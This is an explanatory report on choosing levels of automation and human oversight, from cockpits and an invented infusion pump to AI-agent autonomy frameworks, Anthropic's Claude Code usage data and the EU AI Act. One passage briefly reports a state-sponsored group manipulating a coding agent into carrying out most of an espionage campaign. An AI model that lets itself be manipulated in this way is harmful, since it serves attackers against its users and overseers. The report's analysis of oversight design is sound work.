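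Experiments have produced conflicting results on how harmful short cycles are. Inagaki cites a study by Scallen and colleagues (1995) in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and excessively short cycles disrupted performance. However, Glenn and colleagues (1994) found no harm to flight management, and reactions in a tactical task were faster. The effect may depend on how much a person has to work out after each change, so a minimum interval measured in one job may not suit another.

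Operators' trust also affects whether they accept a transfer. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) found that trust fell when the automation made a mistake and when it was right but the person disagreed. When the automation took safety actions without allowing intervention, trust held steady if it was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but imperfect. Real systems are imperfect, so a designer should expect some loss of trust whenever a machine takes authority. Explaining an action may help, since people who know what the machine detected have less reason to think it was wrong.

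Too much trust can be just as harmful. Inagaki reports an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. In seven trials it correctly warned them to brake harder, but in the eighth it gave no warning. The students responded significantly later in that trial, because they had come to rely on the warning instead of watching the car ahead.

### Air traffic control

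Air traffic control is an obvious candidate for adaptive automation because traffic varies through the day. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended in the 1990s that acquiring and analysing information be highly automated and that people make most decisions. It allowed more automation for low-risk decisions than for high-risk ones. This recommendation takes account of harm but includes no rule for changing the level of automation as traffic grows.

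In the arrival manager that Ruscio and colleagues used in 2024 to demonstrate their GALA framework, the levels of automation for deciding and acting rise in heavy traffic. A working system would also need a traffic threshold for raising the levels, a second threshold for returning the work to the controller, and a display of the current mode. This design is risky because the automation would have the most authority when a failure would be hardest to handle. If it failed, a controller who had stopped giving instructions an hour earlier might suddenly have to direct more aircraft than anyone could manage by hand.

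The arrival manager should therefore raise its level of automation only while controllers could still cope with a failure, or while it could keep the aircraft safely apart in a reduced mode. It could also return the work gradually. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) proposes a design concept for highly autonomous systems in which the person and the automation work in parallel, for example one on goals and the other on plans. When the automation can no longer manage alone, it consults the person and presents information in a form that suits how that person works. For an arrival manager, this might mean asking the controller to choose between two landing sequences instead of returning every aircraft at once.

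### Whether the invented pump should adapt

Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the hospital would gain nothing by setting the invented pump to level 5 when a nurse is nearby and level 6 when the ward is busy, because level 6 never lost more than level 5. Level 6 already allows for the nurse's absence, since the pump acts on its own only if she does not respond within the veto window.

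Switching would also introduce a new error. A nurse who believed the pump was at level 6 might finish another task, expecting it to stop the drug automatically, when it was at level 5 and waiting for approval. On the earlier figures, the expected loss from each alarm left unanswered this way would be 20 units.

A change from level 6 to level 7 might be worthwhile on very busy nights. Suppose the nurse still arrives in time for 70% of alarms but is so hurried that she cancels 30% of the necessary stops she reaches, while judging false alarms as well as before:

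level 6: 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.30 × 100 + 0.4) + 0.3 × 4.0 = 5.68

level 7: 4.0

Level 7 would save 1.68 units per alarm on those nights. If those nights accounted for 10% of all alarms, the average saving over the year would be about 0.17 units per alarm, not counting any confusion the change caused. A second nurse on those nights, or a display that shows more clearly whether the sensor has slipped, might save more without changing the level.

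## Setting levels for AI agents

The invented infusion pump does one thing when its alarm sounds, so the hospital could choose its level of automation by comparing a needless stop with a missed one. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on text that can follow written instructions, chooses and uses tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Choosing a level for an agent is harder because the same agent may read one file, delete another and email a customer within a few minutes.

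Researchers don't agree on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that the word covers systems that use tools, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time. They treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which agents differ. They also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

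Since 2025, several authors have applied levels of automation to agents, usually calling them "levels of autonomy". The four schemes below all consider harm in some way, but none bases the level on the time available.

### What differs from cockpits and cars

The designers of a collision avoidance system know in advance which instructions it can give. An agent's functions depend on what the user asks for, so nobody can list them all before it goes into service. A designer can list the agent's tools instead, but the same tool can do very different amounts of harm. An agent with access to email can send a meeting reminder or a patient's medical records. A single level for the whole agent will therefore be too strict for some actions or too lenient for others.

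Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in ten minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. The review takes more than an hour, so the person either holds up the work or approves actions without reading them.

This urgency differs from the pump's because the reviewer's backlog comes from the agent's own speed, while the nurse's deadline depends on the patient's breathing. In most office work nobody is harmed if the agent waits, so a shortage of reviewing time is a reason to slow the agent down or to review only the most important actions. It justifies letting the agent act alone only if waiting would cause harm, as it might for an agent that disconnects a computer during a cyberattack.

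### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels correspond to five roles for the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The paper illustrates every level with the same agent and the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

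| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Control the user needs | In the research example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Helps on request | Planning the work and approving any action | Suggests search terms while the user does the research |
| L2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over any part at any time | Summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| L3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, but asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback | Asks which literature to explore further |
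| L4, approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approving such actions and setting conditions for approval | Asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
| L5, observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch | Delivers a finished report |

The model, tools and computer stay the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

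At the approver level, the agent waits for permission before consequential actions, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, and takes other actions without asking, as at level 7 or above. None of the five agent levels gives the user a set time to veto an action before the agent takes it, so a designer who wants this has to specify it separately.

Feng and colleagues consider harm mainly in their advice on when to use each level. They recommend L1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise and L4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, although it may be justified in a closed test environment or where a user's interventions would make the result worse.

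Only the L4 definition takes account of harm, by requiring the agent to seek approval for consequential actions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to recognise these actions unless the user has specified them beforehand. If it misses one, the user never receives a request. They also warn that a disengaged user may approve requests without thinking. The definitions set no time limit for the user's reply, and urgency is not a factor in choosing a level.

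### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
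2. The body tests the agent privately.
3. If the evidence holds up, the body issues a certificate for that combination of model, tools and environment.
4. If the developer changes any of these, the certificate needs renewal.

The certificate would set a ceiling for the whole agent instead of one function. It would help developers who combine agents from different companies. If every agent in a system is at L1, for example, they all wait for someone to give them work.

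A certificate would reveal much less about how dangerous an agent is. An L2 agent with access to a company's bank account could do more harm than an L5 agent in a closed simulation. Feng and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they see similar risks in an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. A buyer would therefore need a separate safety assessment, which Feng and colleagues suggest developers could prepare alongside the autonomy case.

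### Rating impact separately from autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent's impact separately from its autonomy. They describe an agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE driving levels and runs from A.0, at which the agent can act only as its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates, to A.5, at which it needs no oversight.

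Harm is considered under efficacy, the agent's ability to affect its surroundings. Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
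| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Two agents can have the same autonomy and very different efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. They argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

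Like other combined scores, the matrix can give the same level to systems that differ greatly in the harm they could do. A program with complete control over a simulation is at E.3, and so is a machine with constrained control over something physical. The invented pump would probably count as the second kind, so it would share a level with a program that could hurt nobody, even though the pump could let a patient die. Many software agents are also hard to place. For example, an agent that deletes a company's live database is not in a simulation, does not act through a person and does not move a physical object.

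Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance. In a footnote, they suggest that accounting for speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could improve it. Speed of action is related to urgency, but a designer would still need to know how long a person has to respond.

### Capability and permission

An employee may be able to sign a contract without being allowed to. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, rating what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5. The A1 to A5 scale is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.0 to A.5.

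| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Perform a single task when called | Carry out the work, using the agent as a tool | C1: perception or simple reasoning |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend | Decide and act | C2: reasoning good enough to help with decisions |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out tasks with several steps | Supervise | C3: planning and using tools for a defined task |
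| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions | C4: planning an open-ended piece of work |
| A5, "mind off" | Run an operation under set policies | Set the policies | C5: monitoring and adapting over long periods |

To choose an allowed level, a reviewer follows these steps:

1. Rate the capability of the whole system. Several simple agents may be able to do together what none could do alone.
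2. Use this rating to find the highest allowed level that is feasible. A C4 system can have no more than A4.
3. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the potential impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. If it isn't, consider lower levels, down to A1.
5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, redesign the system.

One of ExxonMobil's agent systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent directs others to locate the gap, examine the logs for the cause and start a backfill, which reloads the missing data. Each agent is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because it can pursue the whole goal.

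At A4, the system could run backfills without supervision. A badly chosen backfill could corrupt other data that depends on the reloaded records, so the company set the allowed level at A3, where a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues considered A3 acceptable because engineers can compare the result with the original data and undo the backfill. But engineers can undo a bad backfill only if somebody notices the mistake, and Zheng and colleagues also warn that a backfill could reduce data quality silently.

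A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but allow it only A2, so it may recommend equipment but not act. Its conclusions are hard to check against a known answer, and putting equipment of the wrong size down a well is largely irreversible.

The method therefore takes account of harm, and reversibility matters as much as severity. But it sets no threshold for what counts as "acceptable". The company relies on its existing risk questionnaires, and other organisations have to supply their own. An agent at level A3 may need approval before an action, or may act without it if the action is reversible or other safeguards exist. That could mean either level 5 or level 7 on the ten-level scale, so a reviewer has to ask which actions fall under each rule.

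Urgency is not one of the factors, and the steps can only lower the level. This is safe if the agent can wait, as the data agent usually can. It would be dangerous for the invented pump on the busy ward, where prior approval had a much higher average loss than a countdown. A reviewer who uses the method for a time-critical system should ask at step 4 whether a lower level reduces the risk.

### The TrustX classification

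Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, combine Feng and colleagues' levels with other risk factors. ARC does not choose a level. The user enters the agent's level along with other information, and the result is a risk tier with recommended controls:

1. Select one of seven types of agent, such as coding assistants or agents that make purchases.
2. Complete a checklist of properties that indicate whether the system is really an agent. The answers do not affect the tier.
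3. Select one of Feng and colleagues' five levels.
4. Score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.
5. Find the tier. Any score of 3, or autonomy level L5, makes the agent high risk. If the highest score is 2, it is medium risk. An agent is low risk only if every score is 1.
6. Apply the controls for that tier. Low risk requires basics such as documentation and activity logs, medium risk adds measures such as a kill switch, and high risk adds measures such as third-party validation.

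The table applies the rubric to ExxonMobil's data agent. The scores are illustrative, and those for memory, aggregation and data egress are assumptions.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | A person supervises and can intervene |
| Decision scope | 2 | It makes decisions for one business function |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | One step leads to another |
| Action authority | 2 | It can change data |
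| System reach | 2 | It uses several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | Mistakes affect the teams that use the data |
| Persistence | 2 | It keeps a memory during a session |
| Reversibility | 2 or 3 | People can undo repairs, but errors may spread |
| Control authority | 2 | One agent supervises others |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | The data is internal |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It does not combine data in revealing ways |
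| Data egress paths | 1 | Its outputs stay within set limits |

Data agents of this kind would be at L4 under Feng and colleagues' scheme if they seek approval only for consequential actions, and L4 does not raise the risk tier above medium. The tier depends on reversibility, which the rubric scores as 2 for "partially reversible" and 3 for "irreversible or cascading". Zheng and colleagues' description fits either score. The agent is medium risk if it scores 2 and high risk if it scores 3, in which case it may need approval from the board of directors.

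Liu and colleagues designed the rule so that many low scores could not offset one high score. This avoids the main problem with averaging, but it makes the tier very sensitive to one disputed answer. The average of the twelve scores never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it separates low from medium risk. Any agent with an average of 1.5 or more has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out low risk.

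In Liu and colleagues' examples, a single score can change an agent's risk tier. They rate four of their seven typical agents as high risk, three as medium and none as low. A decision support system that only gives advice is high risk because it may handle regulated data. An agent that executes payments and purchases is only medium risk because they score its action authority as 1. But under their rubric, a 1 is for read-only or advisory agents, and full authority to execute transactions is a 3, which would put the agent in the high tier.

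Several dimensions relate to harm, but none directly measures its severity. "Blast radius" measures how many people a mistake affects, so an error that kills one patient could score 1. The reversibility score would have to reflect the severity instead.

Urgency has almost no effect in ARC. Users can tick "real-time decision-making" as one of several additional risk factors, which influences the recommended controls but not the tier. Temporal coupling concerns how errors build up from one action to the next, not deadlines. The autonomy dimension would give the invented pump a 1 if it waited for the nurse's approval and a 2 if it used a countdown. ARC therefore rates the countdown as riskier, even where the nurse is often late.

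### A level for each action

A practical alternative is to set a level for each kind of action, as van Tuijn and colleagues did for their naval boats. The table does this for a version of the data agent, using the ten-level scale. The third action is invented.

| Action | Which error is worse? | Can it wait for a person? | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a gap in the data | Neither does much harm | Yes | Level 7 |
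| Run a backfill | A wrong one may corrupt good data | Usually | Level 5 |
| Pause a job that is overwriting good data | Failing to pause it | Not for long | Level 6, or level 7 if the damage spreads within seconds |

If A2 were the single allowed level for every action, the agent could not pause the faulty job at all, while under A4 it could run a backfill without approval. The table avoids both problems only if the company can predict the kinds of action and a program outside the language model can recognise them. An action that fits none of the rows should need approval unless someone has shown that waiting is more dangerous.

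The company also has to enforce the levels. Zheng and colleagues describe controls that pass the user's identity through to each tool, limit how often the agent can repeat a step and keep a record that nobody can alter. Such controls are necessary because assigning a level to an agent does not ensure that the agent stays within it. Liu and colleagues describe how a state-sponsored group manipulated a coding agent into carrying out most of an espionage campaign, which was disclosed in November 2025. They also report further incidents in 2026, including multi-stage attacks without significant human involvement.

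### Measuring autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that an auditor could use to check a developer's claim about an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help in later rounds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needs to reach that rate.

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 92% with advice. It is at L4 if the required success rate is 80%, but at L3 if the required rate is 90%. The test also seems to measure capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that needs no help is at L5 in the test, even if its designers could easily make it ask before every action. A certificate would instead require evidence that the agent does ask.

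Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried reading an agent's code instead of running the agent, which is cheaper and prevents it from doing any damage during the test. They examined ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: its possible actions, its environment, how its agents interact, whether it consults a person and whether people can monitor it.

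Eight of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for actions, usually because they could run any code. Seven received it for human involvement because their agents could work without consulting anyone. None received it for monitoring because all kept at least some record of what they did.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. It varied by attribute:

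| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the agents interact | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Monitoring | 0.47 |
| Possible actions | 0.30 |

Agreement was lowest on what the agent can do, which is essential for judging harm. Developers can add their own tools to the framework, so its standard settings do not show everything an agent can do. Ten applications are also too few to represent agents in general.

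Code can also be misleading about human involvement. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for a person's input after every step, which Cihon and colleagues rate as lower autonomy. But they note that the agent may continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. An agent with this setting may therefore wait for approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or proceed when time runs out (level 6).

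Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the settings, based on usage data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval.

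| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
| Median time Claude Code works before stopping | About 45 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of these periods | From under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026 |
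| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% for the simplest tasks, 67% for complex ones |
| Customers' tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Anthropic interprets the first two results as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. When a user switches on automatic approval, the same product rises from level 5 to at least level 7 on the ten-level scale. Reviewers therefore need to know what users can change as well as how the designer set up the product.

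The higher interruption rate does not prove that experienced users catch the dangerous actions. Anthropic suggests that they may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more help. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Supervision is also unusually easy in coding, because a user can run the program to see if it works.

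Anthropic had Claude, its own language model, score the tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low risk. Groups with higher scores included calls that retrieved patients' medical records (4.4 for risk, 3.2 for autonomy) and calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit (2.2 for risk, 7.7 for autonomy). Only a few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were tests.

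The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in the sample. The figures cover one company's customers, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions were real or simulated. In manual checks, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower than 87% and 67%.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the agents that such a rule would restrict, but reviewing hundreds of actions is a real problem. Anthropic's data supports a narrower rule that requires approval only for the small share of actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm. This rule would work only if the agent or the software around it could reliably identify those actions, which the study did not test.

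### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring, education and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

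Article 14 therefore treats autonomy as one factor among several, much as critics of the level scales recommend. It does not name time among its three factors, although a short deadline could count as part of the context of use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that overseers need to remain aware of automation bias and be able to stop or override the system's decision. Stopping an agent after it has sent a payment would do little good, so a provider has to consider how quickly the agent acts.

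Liu and colleagues argue that the Act does not account for agents because legislators wrote it before agents became common. Even so, Article 14 is not limited to a particular technology. It could apply to an agent that screened job applicants, as a high-risk system, but usually would not apply to a coding assistant.

The requirement does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 if the system stands alone and from 2 August 2028 if it is part of a regulated product. The later date would probably apply to the invented pump if it used AI to judge the patient's breathing, because the EU regulates medical devices as products.

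The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Those standards could settle how a provider should demonstrate effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an agent has an approval button, but only a trial could show whether people notice the requests they should refuse.

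## Testing whether the chosen level works, and the case for other tools

The choice of level 6 for the invented infusion pump depends on estimates of how often the nurse arrives in time, how well she judges an alarm and how much she relies on the countdown. A test can replace these estimates with measurements and reveal problems the calculations left out, such as the nurse believing the drug has stopped when it is still flowing.

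### What to measure

A test that covers only normal operation tends to favour the more automated design. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The students had to diagnose and repair faults such as a leaking valve while doing two other tasks. Some worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third gave a diagnosis and carried out the repair once the student confirmed it.

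The three aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of the benefit depended on how much each aid automated. But when the aid broke down, students who had used the most automated one had trouble doing the work by hand. Students also relied too much on all three. In two related experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not fully checked it.

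A test of the invented pump should therefore cover four things:

| What to measure | How to measure it for the invented pump | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Count missed and needless stops, and time each response | Reporting only the average time |
| Performance when the automation fails | Take the same measurements after the countdown freezes or the sensor slips | Telling nurses that a failure is coming |
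| Workload | Ask nurses to rate their effort, and measure how well they do another task at the same time | Leaving out the rest of the nurse's job |
| Awareness of the situation | Pause the simulation and ask whether the drug is flowing and what the pump will do next | Asking only at the end, when the nurse has worked out what happened |

The tests should include different kinds of failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, distinguished failures inside the automation, failures of the sensors and equipment it relies on, and mismatches between the automation and the person using it. For the pump, these could be a frozen countdown, a slipped sensor and a nurse who believes the pump is in another mode. A nurse who notices a blank screen at once may still overlook a slipped sensor, because the display looks normal.

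People are often poor at detecting the first failure of a reliable machine and better at detecting later ones. On a real ward most failures will be a surprise, so the first one in the test matters most. Each nurse can provide only one such result, so the test needs many nurses. Suppose nurses overlook a slipped sensor in 10% of cases at level 5 and 20% at level 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 200 nurses at each level. A single hospital could instead measure how long nurses take to notice the failure, which may reveal a difference with fewer people, or it could run the test jointly with other hospitals.

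For the test to be realistic, the simulated patient should deteriorate at rates taken from hospital records, including the fastest. The nurse should start where she would normally be, with other patients to look after, and should not know the deadline. Because no one is actually harmed, the hospital can score each error with the harm ratings from its earlier calculation. It should also test both levels with the nurse at the bedside and two rooms away, since the better level may depend on where she is.

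### Whether levels predict the results

Testing would be less necessary if the level of automation reliably predicted how people perform. In an early attempt to find out whether it does, Endsley and Kaber compared the ten levels of their taxonomy in a 1999 experiment. Students had to deal with moving targets on a screen before the targets collided or ran out of time, and the automation sometimes failed.

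The students performed best in normal operation when the computer implemented the actions, but they recovered worse from a failure if they had not been implementing actions themselves. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and awareness was better, but performance improved only slightly. These effects depended on which function the computer performed, so a higher level of automation was not simply better or worse than a lower one.

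Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies. They ranked the designs in each study by "degree of automation", which is higher if the machine does more at a given stage or also takes over later stages such as deciding and acting. They then compared this ranking with the ranking of the results, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

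tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose performance is worst at a low degree of automation, best at a medium one and in between at a high one. Two of the three pairs of degrees are in the same order in both rankings and one is in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed.

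| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Results as automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no relation in 3 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, better in 1, little or no relation in 3 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | Better in 3, no relation in 5 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no relation in 4 |
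| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, better in 2, no relation in 4 |

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation helps when it works but makes its failures harder to handle. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that automation helps in routine use is stronger than the evidence that it makes failures harder to handle, which comes from only nine studies with mixed results. Endsley and Kaber's experiment contributes a tau of almost zero for recovery from a failure. This fits their finding that recovery depended on who implemented the actions, because that role doesn't shift steadily to the computer as the level rises. In their taxonomy, the computer implements the actions at level 3 but shares the task with the person at level 4.

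The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off was much sharper when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six studies that compared designs on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure comes from only two of the six studies, both conducted by the same three Berlin researchers. It is reasonable to expect trouble at this boundary, since someone who still chooses the actions has a reason to follow what is happening, but two experiments are not enough to set a general limit there.

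According to NASA-hosted slides on the trade-off, transparency, which helps people stay aware of what is happening, can reduce the problems that arise when automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues did not detect a difference between types of display in their meta-analysis, but they thought they had too few studies to rule one out.

### Weighing routine gains against losses at failure

Even a firmly established trade-off would not determine the best level, because that also depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm follows. Suppose the nurse on the invented pump's busy ward relies on the countdown, so she arrives in time for only 40% of alarms at level 6, compared with 70% at level 5. Her average loss at level 6 is then 2.96 units per alarm while the countdown works. If the countdown freezes, the drug stops only if she stops it:

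level 6 with a frozen countdown: 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) × 100 + 0.4 = 12.8

Level 5 has a loss of 7.1 and no countdown that could freeze. Level 6 therefore does much better in normal operation and much worse when its countdown freezes, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Level 6 is still the better choice unless the countdown freezes in more than about 42% of alarms.

The result is different in an intensive care unit where the nurse always arrives in time at level 5, with a loss of 1.4. If relying on the countdown means she arrives in time in only 90% of cases, the loss at level 6 is 1.66 when the countdown works and 3.3 when it freezes. Level 5 is then better even if the countdown never fails.

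### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing tasks they could learn in a few hours. In their 2018 reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four studies with other participants and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. The table gives the tau values for these five studies, with a dash where there is no result.

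| Participants and task | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Reported workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, routing drones | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel, a futuristic drone task | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, several tasks at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, in a full simulator | 1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear operators, in a full simulator | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

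Only the pilots show the expected routine gain, and the nuclear operators' awareness improved instead of declining as expected. But a zero means only that the study found no statistically significant difference, which is common in small studies. The drone-routing study had six participants, and the other drone study had three at each level. The table is good evidence that researchers have rarely tested the trade-off with professionals, but much weaker evidence that the trade-off does not affect them.

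*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) is the full report of Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear study. In a simulator of a complete control room, eight crews of three carried out a procedure both by hand and with the help of a computerised system at three degrees of automation. In every scenario a valve stayed open when it should have closed. More automation did not detectably change the crews' workload or how well they handled the fault, and it was associated with better awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

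Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the system that guided the crews through the procedure kept working.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which measurements were important, which may test general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and the study gave this too little weight.
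- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance.

The last objection is the most damaging, because a study that measures only one side of a trade-off cannot rule it out. The sample was also small. Even if all eight crews had handled the fault correctly at one level, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 31%. The crews also met the same kind of fault in all four scenarios, so they may have been expecting it after the first.

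The objection about the valve is more debatable. Operators need automation to help when the plant goes wrong, so a broken valve is a realistic test. But it tests whether automation helps when something in the plant fails, while the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. With the invented pump, a hospital needs to know both whether the countdown helps when a patient's breathing fails and what happens when the countdown itself fails.

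Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in a reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They saw no reason to dismiss a result merely because it showed no difference, and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. A Bayesian analysis could help distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, because it compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect".

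The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's classification of automation failures. One critic accepted the broken valve as a realistic failure but repeated most of the other objections. As evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, the critic attributed 58% of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation to out-of-the-loop problems or poor awareness. These cases show that professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, but not that the risk increases with the level of automation, because the list omits flights on which crews noticed the problem in time. Two commentators from nuclear regulation shared the concern that laboratory experiments generally do not predict performance in complex process control.

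### How far the experiments varied harm or time

These studies provide almost no evidence on whether the best level changes with harm or urgency. Onnasch and colleagues looked for other influences on the trade-off, including participants' expertise and training, the number of tasks and the type of display, but did not examine the harm an error could cause or the time available. The nuclear study kept the type of fault the same, so it could not show whether a more dangerous or faster one would favour a different level.

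In one experiment in the meta-analysis, the time pressure changed along with the level. As Manzey and colleagues explain, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them within a fixed time. Participants with the more automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and did better after it broke down. The veto window might have encouraged them to check, but practice also had a strong effect, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the level from that of the time limit.

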